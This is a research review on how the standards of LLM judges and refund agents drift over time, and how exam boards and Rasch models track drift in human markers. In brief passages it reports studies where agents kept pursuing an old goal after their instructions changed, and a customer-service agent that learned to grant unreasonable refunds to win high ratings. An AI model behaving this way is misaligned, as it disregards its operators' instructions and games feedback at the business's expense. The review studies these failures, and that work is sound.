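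In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions after 15 steps, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. This is the reverse of criterion drift, because the policy changed while the agents' behaviour did not.

### Long sessions and failing memories

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, the longest of which ran to thousands of steps. At various points, the researchers copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that earlier questions couldn't influence later answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the neutral tone of an assistant. The researchers compared these answers with ones given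 after meaningless text of the same length.

In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. This gap averaged 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions. It had already appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to save space, changed the gap by an average of 0.03 points over 169 occasions. A later extension found a gap of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

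These results concern tone, so they don't show whether a coding agent would also accept weaker evidence. Even the size of the change in tone is doubtful, because five judges from different model families disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. So whether a study finds drift in another model can depend on the judge's own standard.

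Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten agent memory systems in more than 400 simulated runs of 50 to 200 sessions, checking answers against known facts. By session 50, a system that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the facts when it ran on GPT-4o mini and 56% on GPT-6 Luna. A simple system that stored the raw conversations lost none, but it gave outdated answers about more than half of the facts that had changed.

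Forgetting and poor retrieval could affect refund verdicts without changing the agent's standard. If the retailer extends its returns window and the agent retrieves the old 30-day entry, it will deny valid requests made after day 30. A manager watching the approval rate might conclude that the agent has become stricter about evidence. Correcting the entry would solve the problem, but telling the agent to be more lenient would introduce another error.

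### Stored verdicts as precedents

An agent may also save its verdicts and look up similar ones when a new request arrives. What it saves could influence the direction of any drift. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that collect past evaluations into pools of failures or critique templates and use them in later cases. A pool of failures would contain mostly rejections. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) considers agents that save highly rated interactions and retrieve the ones most similar to a new request. If customers give higher ratings after approvals than after denials, such a memory will fill up with approvals.

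Yao et al. varied this kind of memory while holding the cases fixed. They paraphrased nine public policies and wrote 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. With each request, the model saw three past cases that differed from it in only a few details.

In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. It approved none of six when the record showed three weaker claims as denied, and all six when the record showed the same claims as approved. Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded verdicts from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

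The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, through the same contrast as in threshold priming, so the facts and verdicts in an accurate record have opposing effects. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests with no past cases, 40.0% when shown strong cases correctly recorded as approved, and 32.1% when shown weak cases correctly recorded as denied. Both kinds of accurate record therefore made it stricter on close calls.

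Smaller models followed the verdicts recorded in memory more than larger models did. Changing those verdicts from denial to approval raised approvals by 28.2 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 23.3 in GPT-6 Luna, but Yao et al. detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol, also a larger model, moved 7.9 points away from the recorded verdicts with one set of past cases. But memory still affected the larger models. When a keyword search supplied past cases with correct verdicts, Opus's agreement with a panel of human annotators fell by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4.

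The effect also depends on how similar the past cases are to the current request. For DeepSeek, near-copies of a different request under the same policy had an effect of 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When a keyword search chose the best matches from a store that held near-copies of the current request, the effect was 71.0 points. Removing those near-copies reduced it to 25.1 points.

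These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if an agent's verdicts became its later precedents. Suppose that a change in its instructions permanently raises approval of borderline requests by 5 points, and that the agent follows recorded verdicts in proportion to the share of approvals among them. With a 71-point effect, the increase would be 5 points in the first batch, 8.6 in the second and 11.1 in the third, and it would level off at 5/(1 − 0.71), or about 17. With a 25-point effect, it would level off at 6.7. An agent could plausibly become more lenient over time in this way, and the same arithmetic applies to a change towards strictness. This is a prediction, because Yao et al. tested single decisions. Individual kinds of request might also change less smoothly. For example, the hot-water request could keep receiving whichever verdict it received first.

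Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran an agent that learned from its own history. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B saved its interactions and customers' ratings. The researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. The share of unsafe answers stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly rose. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

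Of the long-running studies, this one comes closest to showing a refund agent becoming more lenient, and the change was sudden. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated history and ten queries. The study also counted only unsafe answers. Without the approval rate for valid requests, we can't tell whether the agent lowered its criterion or became worse at recognizing bad claims.

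Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases with ready-made memories, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of these on average, and in none when they had no memories. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material reduced the rate to 51.4%. Yao et al. also had partial success with a warning that past decisions might be wrong, which lowered the effect of recorded verdicts on DeepSeek from 39.0 to 21.8 points.

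Memory can make an agent stricter too. In a scenario from *MemEvoBench*, an agent remembers that cheap gifts have no warranty and rejects every repair request that involves a gift.

### New versions of the same judge

A model update can change every verdict from one day to the next. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay judges measured this directly. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the main data, although no outside body confirmed the date. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam and 1,400 English essays from a public dataset. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before it could score the English ones.

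The version comparisons use the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The old and new model versions scored the same essays with the same instructions, so a different mix of essays can't explain any difference in their scores.

| Old version → new version | Change in average score | The new version is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | More lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | Stricter |
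| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | Stricter |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | More lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Stricter |

To test whether chance could explain these changes, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the score differences many times and each time recorded the largest average change across the five comparisons. All five real changes exceeded the 99th percentile of the recorded values. The largest real change, 133 points, amounts to two-thirds of a grade step on each of the exam's five criteria.

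The direction of one update did not predict the direction of the next. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. The five changes averaged 79 points in size, but they went in both directions, so their signed average was only −11 points, slightly towards strictness.

The new versions' scores correlated with human scores about as well as the old versions' did, with no correlation changing by more than 0.03. This resembles a shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement with human scores would stay the same when severity changed, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. The prediction failed because agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which also falls when a judge's scores are higher or lower overall than the human scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 while the correlation rose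 from 0.51 to 0.53.

All twelve judges ran on one hosting platform, so the comparisons can't separate a change in the model from a change in the software that serves it. Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using downloadable models with fixed weights. In a preregistered study of 14,882 calls, they had old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, contrary to the common expectation that newer judges are harsher. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed test cases, but the difference was weaker on the full set of proposals, so Zhang and Yang call the direction of the change only suggestive.

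A larger problem was not visible in the average scores. The judges gave 93% of the proposals' scores the same value, and changing versions replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Two random selections of that size would differ by 70% on average, so the choice of proposals was close to random. Because such a change affects more than the criterion, Zhang and Yang distinguish between a shift in the overall level of scores, a change in the order of cases, and a loss of fine distinctions. Subtracting a constant from every score could correct only the shift in level.

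A model update can also damage an agent's memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model inside memory systems at session 30, those that rewrite their own notes sometimes lost facts they would otherwise have kept. In the worst case, a system lost an additional 64% of its stored facts. Systems that store raw conversations lost nothing.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and found signs of policy changes that the companies had not made public. Even if a company makes such a change deliberately, it is criterion drift for a website that relies on the service to enforce its own unchanged rules.

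The problem is older than language model judges. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites Pozzobon's 2023 study of the Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models being tested.

### Speed and direction

| Source of change | Speed | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
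| Earlier verdicts in the conversation | Within five verdicts, or after one audit | Probably lenient | Temkit; Mazaheri and Mazaheri |
| Pressure from a manager | Within three messages | Towards what the manager wants | Voroshilov |
| Stored verdicts | As soon as the agent retrieves them; possibly gradual if its verdicts feed back | Towards the recorded verdict in four of seven models | Yao et al. |
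| Stored customer ratings | Sudden, after one rewarded refund | Lenient | Shao and colleagues |
| New model version | At the switch | Either | Sunkavalli; Zhang and Yang |

The evidence of drift is strongest for model updates, because the judges scored identical cases before and after the update and the changes appeared in several model families. Feedback through stored verdicts is the most likely way for slow, cumulative drift to occur, but none of these studies has observed it.

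Comparing agents can help a retailer find out why an agent's standard changed. A new model version affects every agent that runs it, starting on the same date, while stored verdicts affect only the agents that share a memory. If two refund agents run the same model with separate memories and only one becomes more lenient on comparable requests, the retailer should check that agent's memory before the model.

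## How do examination boards detect and correct drift in human markers?

An agent's verdicts from January and June are hard to compare because the requests are different. Examination boards have the same problem with human markers, who score different students' answers on different days. The boards address it by mixing answers with known scores into a marker's ordinary work and by having markers score some older answers again.

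### Training and the qualifying test

In spring 2017, about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories took English tests online. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes the work of 1,329 people who scored short written answers from these tests on a scale from 0 to 2. The markers first studied a rubric, a written description of what earns each score, then read example answers for each score and marked practice sets with feedback.

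To qualify, a marker had to agree with the experts on at least seven of the ten answers in one of two sets. A marker who gave any answer a score two points away from the experts' score automatically failed that set.

A test this short lets many weak markers through. Leaving aside the two-point rule, someone who agrees with the experts only 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting at least seven out of ten in one or both sets. The result still slightly predicted later work. Markers who had been two points off during the test later made average errors about 0.02 points larger than comparable colleagues did. Markers' education and previous marking experience made no detectable difference.

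*Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) studied 567 markers who worked for English boards on the 2003 A-level examinations, usually taken at 18, across 22 papers. The markers trained for a day in teams of about five, each led by a supervisor, and then submitted ten marked scripts. Five were photocopies of scripts that every marker of that paper marked, and the principal examiner set the correct marks for these. The other five were original scripts, which the supervisor marked again. If the supervisor had doubts, the marker had to send more scripts and could lose the job.

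On the photocopied scripts, differences between teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and differences between markers in the same team for 6%. The supervisors hadn't set the correct marks for these scripts, so their scoring can't explain the differences between teams. Baird, Meadows and colleagues conclude that supervisors created local marking cultures during training, which seems right unless the teams differed beforehand. A supervisor with a slightly wrong standard could therefore pass that standard on to a whole team.

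### Checks during live marking

In the American operation, experts had already scored 5% of the answers that markers received during live work, and markers couldn't tell which ones. These answers are anchor cases in the sense used for the refund agent. A second marker independently scored another 15% of answers. Team leaders used both sets of results to decide whose work to re-read, and gave those markers feedback.

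The hidden answers measure severity directly. If a marker's scores average 0.2 points below the experts' scores, the marker is 0.2 points too harsh on those answers. Second marking only shows whether two markers disagree, so it won't detect drift if all the markers become more lenient together.

English boards run similar checks on scanned pieces of examination scripts, called clips. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) describe two in *Marker effects and examination reliability*. Markers receive some clips that the chief examiner has already marked, without being told which ones they are. Team leaders also re-mark a selection of ordinary clips, and they can see the original mark as they do so.

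Seeing the original mark probably makes a supervisor agree with it more often. In the A-level data, markers appeared more accurate on 17 of the 22 papers when judged by a supervisor who could see their marks than when judged against correct marks the principal examiner had set in advance. For papers with detailed mark schemes, the median discrepancy was 1.0% of the maximum mark under the supervisors and 1.4% under the principal examiner, and for papers where markers made one overall judgment, it was 2.0% and 2.7%. Some of this difference may have arisen because the markers chose which original scripts to submit, but earlier experiments also found closer agreement when the second marker could see the first mark. A retailer that asks staff to review an agent's refunds should hide the agent's verdict until the staff have reached their own.

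### Rescoring last year's answers

When a test reuses a question from last year, the board needs to know whether this year's markers apply the same standard. It can have them rescore a sample of last year's answers. The board then compares the original and new scores in a rescore table.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that checking whether the average score has gone up or down can give the wrong result, because boards often choose which answers to rescore by their original scores. A board might, for example, take equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring answers so that it has enough of each.

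Suppose markers score a question as correct or incorrect, and last year they accepted 80% of all answers. The board picks 100 answers that they accepted and 100 that they rejected. It also knows how often a second marker accepted answers of each kind last year. The table shows how many of the selected answers new markers might accept under three different standards.

| Original score | Answers chosen | Accepted by a second marker last year | Accepted this year, same standard | Accepted this year, more lenient | Accepted this year, harsher |
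|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| Incorrect | 100 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| Total accepted | 100 originally | 130 | 130 | 150 | 100 |
| Implied share of all answers accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% | 87% | 68% |

Even with an unchanged standard, the number of accepted answers rises from 100 to 130. Some of last year's rejected answers were borderline, and markers accept many of these on a second reading. They also reject some previously accepted answers, but too few to offset the increase, because accepted answers make up only half of the sample, compared with 80% of the full set. An ordinary paired t-test on the 200 answers gives t = 4.4, which looks like very strong evidence of leniency.

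The error can also hide real drift. In the last column, the new markers accept 100 of the 200 answers, so the average hasn't changed. But if they marked all of last year's answers, they would accept 68% instead of 80%.

The paired test assumes that the board drew one random sample from all the answers, so the original totals could have varied. Here the board fixed those totals in advance at 100 each, which makes each group a separate sample (product-multinomial sampling). The board's choice of totals doesn't affect the probability of each new score given the original score, so the correct test compares those probabilities with the ones from last year's second marking.

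One of the statistics that Donoghue and Sgammato examine combines the comparisons as follows:

E = Σ wₖ(yₖ − xₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

For answers with original score k, xₖ is the average score from last year's second marker, yₖ is the average score from this year's marker, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference. The weight wₖ is the share of all last year's answers that received score k. For the lenient markers in the table, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.07, and the denominator is about 0.033. E is therefore about 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. For markers with an unchanged standard, E is 0.

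Donoghue and Sgammato also give a small example, but its row and column labels appear to be swapped. With the labels exchanged, the example shows that markers who behave identically can look stable, harsher or more lenient, depending only on which answers the board chose.

They then simulated 78,750 combinations of sample size, selection method and marker behaviour, with 1,000 runs of each. The paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each score, but it worked properly when the sample had the same proportions of scores as the full set of answers. The tests that used last year's second marking had average false-alarm rates of 1.2–2.2% whatever the selection method, and on average they detected 75–79% of real changes. These detection rates may be optimistic for ordinary drift, because the smallest simulated shift in severity was half a standard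 deviation of answer quality.

A proportional sample avoids the problem but may contain very few answers with rare scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, therefore mixes the two methods. The better test also needs a second set of scores from the first year, which a board can't collect once the markers have changed. A retailer could make the same mistake by testing a new agent on equal numbers of old approvals and old denials.

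### Control charts and false alarms

Boards must also decide how large a discrepancy justifies intervening. A control chart, borrowed from factory quality control, plots a marker's average discrepancy over time and flags any point outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors above and below the expected value.

The American figures imply that discrepancies between markers and experts had a standard deviation of about 0.41 points per answer, assuming harsh and lenient errors roughly balanced. A marker who scores 400 answers in a day would see about 20 hidden ones. The standard error of the day's average would be about 0.09 points, so the limits would be about 0.27 points either side of zero.

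A marker whose standard never moves will cross these limits on 0.27% of days. With 1,329 markers, that means three or four false alarms a day. Limits of two standard errors would raise the number to about 60. Each alarm takes a supervisor's time, and a marker who is corrected unnecessarily may overreact.

But wide limits are slow to catch small changes. If a marker becomes harsher by one standard error, a chart with the wider limits takes 44 days on average to flag it, which is longer than many marking periods. A chart with the narrower limits takes about six days. A cumulative sum chart suits gradual drift better because it adds up small discrepancies in the same direction from day to day. With one common setting, it flags the same shift in about ten days and raises a false alarm about once every 465 days.

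Hidden answers vary in difficulty, which these calculations ignore. In the American data, differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 3% for differences between markers. A marker who receives several difficult answers in one day could cross the limits without any change in standard, so a good chart has to allow for which answers the marker saw.

### How often do markers drift?

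Human markers show no general tendency to become more lenient, and the studies reviewed by Baird, Hayes and colleagues have conflicting results. In one by Congdon and McQueen (2000), ten markers scored writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over a week, and nine became harsher while one became more lenient. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) followed 78 markers of extended English writing for several weeks and found that they were slightly harsher at the end, on average. Lunz and Stahl (1990) found that severity rose and then fell in two of the three examinations they studied. Essay markers were severe in the third half-day session and clinical examiners in the second. Both groups then became more lenient, though the change was statistically significant only for the clinical examiners.

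Later studies found more stability on average, but individual markers shifted a lot. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied national curriculum tests in England and found no overall trend in severity, though individual markers varied widely over time. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders were similarly accurate and changed in similar ways. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used 28 check essays to analyse 101 markers of an American English literature examination. A small proportion became significantly harsher or more lenient. When a marker's standard moved, it usually did so at a single check rather than as part of a trend, so a supervisor who reacts to one bad result may be correcting a shift that has already passed.

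The 2017 American operation provides the most data, with 644,670 scores on hidden answers. The markers as a group became neither more nor less accurate over time, though individuals varied from day to day. The study measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a marker who went from slightly too harsh to too lenient by the same amount would look unchanged. The result therefore doesn't rule out drift in severity.

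Markers who become more lenient may be moving towards the correct standard. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, examined checks on markers of a 2008 English writing test. Most changes in severity were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, though, new markers started 0.9 marks too harsh and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, new markers had become more lenient by about half a mark and experienced markers by a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the experts' marking.

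Statistically detectable drift can also have little effect on students' results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly harsher on some aspects of writing and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Each result combined many scores, so opposite errors could partly cancel out. Errors can't cancel out this way when a customer's refund depends on a single decision.

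All these studies may understate how much markers drift when nobody intervenes, because boards were checking the markers throughout and could remove the worst ones.

### Does feedback help?

Boards are better at detecting drift than at showing they can correct it. The most direct test comes from California's Golden State Examination. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated each marker's severity in five successive periods. During the marking, they gave this information to the table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the markers. They planned to compare markers who received feedback with a control group.

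The comparison failed, and Hoskens and Wilson believed this was because the table leaders had contaminated it. A leader who learns that one marker is too harsh may well start advising everyone differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feedback works.

The markers drifted towards the group average, with harsh markers becoming more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Some of this movement may be due to chance rather than the board's feedback. A marker may look unusually harsh in the first period because of the particular essays they were given, and will then tend to look more normal in the second. Moving towards the average also helps only if the average is right. If the whole group is too lenient, a marker who was correct at the start will become less accurate by moving towards it.

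The 2008 English markers improved over their five checks, but they knew they were being checked and could lose their jobs over poor results. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from the threat of dismissal.

Attali (2020) notes in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* that markers rarely receive feedback straight after scoring an answer because preparing it takes so much work. Attali proposes selecting suitable responses automatically to reduce this work.

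Removing a marker is a more certain remedy, but it makes later comparisons harder. If ten out of 100 markers are half a mark too harsh and the board dismisses them, the average score rises by about 0.05 marks even though no marker's standard has changed. A board can instead keep its markers and adjust the scores afterwards. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes correcting scores for measured drift and using statistical models of raters to estimate the most accurate score for each answer. Many-facet Rasch models are an example of the second method, and some, such as the one in Uto's (2022) *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, let each marker's severity change over time.

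### What hidden checks assume about a marker

A record of past checks is useful only if it still describes how the marker works now. Boards can assume that a marker stays consistent over a few days, and Baird, Hayes and colleagues found no sign of drift within a single marking period. The assumption is weaker over longer periods. In their psychology data, a marker's severity in one year had no significant correlation with severity in another, while in geography the correlation was moderate. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers 2002 to 2014, also found that individual markers' characteristics were not stable. Last year's record is therefore a poor substitute for testing a marker again.

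Hidden checks also depend on markers forgetting the answers they have scored. The American operation had about 35 hidden answers per question, and the average marker scored 485 of them in total. A marker who recognized an answer and remembered the score could repeat it even if their standard had since drifted. People who read hundreds of similar answers a day probably remember few of them, but an agent with stored notes could retrieve them all.

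The last assumption is that markers treat hidden and live answers alike. Hiding the checks stops markers from taking special care over them, but the answers must also resemble ordinary work. Baird, Hayes and colleagues found that the English boards used small sets of hidden answers that they had not chosen at random. Markers' severity on these answers correlated only moderately with their severity on live work, as measured by team leaders' re-marking. Some of the mismatch must come from small samples and from team leaders seeing the original marks. Even so, a marker who looks sound on the hidden answers may be too harsh or too lenient on the rest.

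## How does a many-facet Rasch model track a changing standard?

A marker who looks harsh on hidden checks may have received the hardest answers that day. A many-facet Rasch model separates the severity of each marker from the quality of each answer by estimating both together from the same scores. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for people answering test questions. In 1989, Michael Linacre extended it to include markers and other influences on a score, which are the "facets" in the name.

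### From verdicts to a scale

For the refund agent, the simplest version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θₙ − αₜ

P is the probability that the agent approves case n in period t. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of approval, in logits. θₙ is the merit of the case, or how strongly its evidence supports approval, and αₜ is the agent's severity in that period. When merit equals severity, the agent approves half the time.

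Suppose that severity falls by 0.5 logits between January and June.

| Case | Merit minus severity, January | Approved in January | Approved in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | −3 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Borderline | 0 | 50% | 62.2% |
| Clearly valid | 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% |

The odds of approval rise by the same factor in each row, about 1.65 (e to the power 0.5). One number can therefore describe the whole change in standard, even though the approval rate rises by 12 points for the borderline case and only 2 for the valid one. That constant factor is an assumption, and an agent that relaxed its standard only for requests with photographs wouldn't fit the model.

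Severity resembles the criterion value c, but c also falls when forged receipts improve. In the Rasch model, better forgeries count as stronger evidence and leave severity unchanged, as long as something keeps the scale fixed from month to month.

### Ordered scores and several conditions

Many policies need more than a yes or no. The agent might score each request 0, 1 or 2 on three conditions: whether the customer's identity is established, whether the item is eligible, and whether the evidence shows damage. (Researchers usually call these criteria, but here "criterion" already means the cut-off.) The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, sets out a model for such scores. If severity can change over time, it becomes

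ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼₜ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that agent j gives case n a score of k on condition i in period t, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The term βᵢ is the difficulty of the condition, αⱼₜ is the agent's severity in that period, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from a score of k − 1 to k.

For example, let τ₁ be −1 and τ₂ be 1, and take a case whose merit exactly offsets the difficulty and the severity. A score of 1 is then e (about 2.72) times as likely as a 0 or a 2, so the probabilities of scores 0, 1 and 2 are 21%, 58% and 21%. If severity falls by 0.5 logits, they become 12%, 55% and 33%. The probability of a 1 hardly changes, so a manager who counted only the 1s would see little sign of drift.

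The guide applies the model, with constant severities, to 18 raters who scored essays in a test of German as a foreign language. Despite extensive training, the harshest and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart, about a third of the range among the examinees. The model estimated that Rater 14 was 2.85 logits more severe than Rater 10. Their average scores were almost the same, 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5, because Rater 14 had received stronger essays. For essays of average quality, the model estimated scores of 3.15 from Rater 14 and 3.94 from Rater 10.

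### Why more verdicts don't settle the question

The German raters had essays in common. Without such links, the model can't distinguish a change in the agent from a change in its cases, and the proof takes one line. Suppose that the agent judges one set of requests in January and a different set in June. Take any merits and severities that fit the verdicts, then add the same number c to the merit of every June request and to the agent's June severity. For each June request,

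(θₙ + c) − (αₜ + c) = θₙ − αₜ

so the probability of approval stays the same. The January probabilities don't change either, because nothing in January has moved. The two sets of values therefore give every possible record of verdicts the same probability, and no record, however long, can favour one over the other. With c = 0.5, an agent that became half a logit more lenient turns into a steady agent that received better requests. Ordered scores and extra conditions don't help, since the same c cancels out of those equations too.

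Statistical software may still return an answer, because analysts add assumptions that fix the scale. One common assumption sets the average severity to zero. If an analyst does this separately for each month, the results cannot show any drift that all the agents share. Another, which Uto uses, is that every case comes from one distribution of merit. That was reasonable for essays in random order. But if a retailer's requests really were better in June, the same assumption would make the improvement look like leniency.

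### Linking one period to the next

A case that the agent judges in both months solves the problem. Its log-odds of approval are θₙ − α₁ in January and θₙ − α₂ in June. Subtracting the January value from the June value cancels the case's merit, θₙ, and leaves α₁ − α₂, the fall in severity. If the agent approves the case on 50% of attempts in January and 62.2% in June, severity has fallen by 0.5 logits. The earlier adjustment no longer works, because adding c to this case's merit would also change its January probability.

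A human reviewer who judges requests from both months can also provide the link, if the reviewer's standard stays constant. But if the reviewer becomes half a logit more lenient along with the agent, the model will estimate that the agent's standard stayed the same and the requests improved.

The retailer could instead use verdicts from a panel of experts to fix the merit of some anchor cases in advance. Shared cases show how far the agent has moved since January even without fixed values. Fixing the values also shows how far the agent is from the experts' standard, which matters if it was already too lenient in January.

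Anchor cases are needed even when a second agent judges the same requests. Suppose that agents A and B both judge all the June requests, and both have become 0.5 logits more lenient since January. Adding 0.5 to each agent's June severity and to the merit of every June request leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the verdicts are equally consistent with two steady agents judging better requests. The Rasch model can measure the difference in severity between A and B, but not a shift they share. Agents that run the same language model are likely to shift together when its provider updates it. If both agents also judged the same anchor cases in January and June, their greater leniency would show up as more approvals of those cases in June.

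Judges can be compared without all seeing every case if the design is connected, meaning that a chain of shared cases and judges joins each judge to all the others. The Council of Europe guide gives an example with ten examinees and four raters. If one rater scores each of the first nine examinees and all four score the tenth, the design is connected with only 13 of the 40 possible pairings. A design with more scores can still be disconnected if two raters share one group of examinees and the other two share another. In the German test, Rater 6 connected the design by scoring two of the essays assigned to each of the other 17 raters. Without those 34 essays, the raters would have formed three groups that could not be compared with each other.

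Incomplete designs reduce precision somewhat. Li, Wang and Xie (2020), in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, simulated ten markers and 500 students using a related model that diagnoses separate skills. Having three markers score each student instead of all ten reduced the number of scores by about 70% and raised the average error of the model's estimates from 0.16 to about 0.23.

Adding judges who read the same material also provides less information than the standard model implies. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) explains that the standard model treats several ratings of one answer as independent evidence of a student's ability, so with enough raters it would appear to measure ability perfectly from a handful of answers. In a refund request, for example, an unusually persuasive photograph might sway every judge in the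 same direction, so their ratings would not be independent evidence. The hierarchical model gives each answer an unobserved ideal score, and each rater's score depends on that ideal score. The uncertainty about a student then can't fall below what would remain if the same answers were marked perfectly.

### Three ways to let severity change

Once the periods share cases, the analyst has to decide how severity may move between them.

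| Model | Severity of agent j in period t | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common time effect | αⱼ + λₜ | Agents that move in opposite directions |
| Separate severities | αⱼₜ, with no connection between periods | Small changes, if each period has few verdicts |
| Markov model | αⱼₜ, centred on αⱼ in the previous period | Sudden changes, if each period has few verdicts |

The common time effect, λₜ, shifts every agent by the same amount in a given period. If one agent becomes 0.5 logits stricter and another 0.5 logits more lenient, λₜ stays at zero. Estimating a separate severity for each agent in each month captures these opposite shifts, but four agents over 12 months then need 48 estimates, each based only on that month's verdicts and the links between months.

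Uto's Markov model uses the fact that a marker's severity today is usually close to yesterday's. It assumes that

αⱼₜ ~ N(αⱼ,ₜ₋₁, σⱼ)

Severity in each period follows a normal distribution centred on the previous period's severity. Its standard deviation, σⱼ, differs between markers, and a larger σⱼ means the marker drifts more. The analyst also specifies in advance how much drift is likely. In a simulation where two or three markers scored each examinee, assuming almost no drift led to underestimates of real changes in severity, while allowing for a lot of drift made stable markers appear to drift.

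The link between periods can make the model underestimate a sudden shift. Suppose that σⱼ is fixed at 0.135, the middle of the range expected under Uto's default setting, and that last month's severity is known exactly. Suppose also that the estimate from this month's verdicts alone is a fall of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. The model would estimate a fall of only 0.16. With enough verdicts to reduce the standard error to 0.05, it would estimate a fall of 0.44. In practice, the model estimates σⱼ from the data, so a large jump raises σⱼ and loosens the link, but it may not loosen it much if there are only a few months of sparse data.

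When the date of a change is known, a simpler approach seems better. The Council of Europe guide repeats Linacre's advice to treat a problem rater as two raters, one before retraining and one after. A retailer could treat an agent as two raters in the same way, one before a model update and one after, as long as both versions judge some of the same cases. The model would then estimate the two severities without pulling them toward each other.

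### How well does the Markov model work?

Uto simulated 100 to 500 examinees, five or ten markers, and three or five periods, with strong drift in 40% of the markers. The table compares the typical error in estimated severity with and without the Markov link. One unit on the severity scale equals 1.7 logits.

| Markers per examinee | Error without link | Error with link | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
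| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 32% |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 | 26% |
| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 | 31% |

Uto's conclusion that the link helps more when data are scarce holds for the absolute reduction in error but not for the percentage reduction. Estimates of the examinees' ability barely improved, with the error falling from 0.569 to 0.552 when two markers scored each examinee. The simulation also favoured the Markov model, because Uto generated the data with that model. The simulation doesn't show how the model would perform on a judge whose standard stays constant for months and then changes suddenly.

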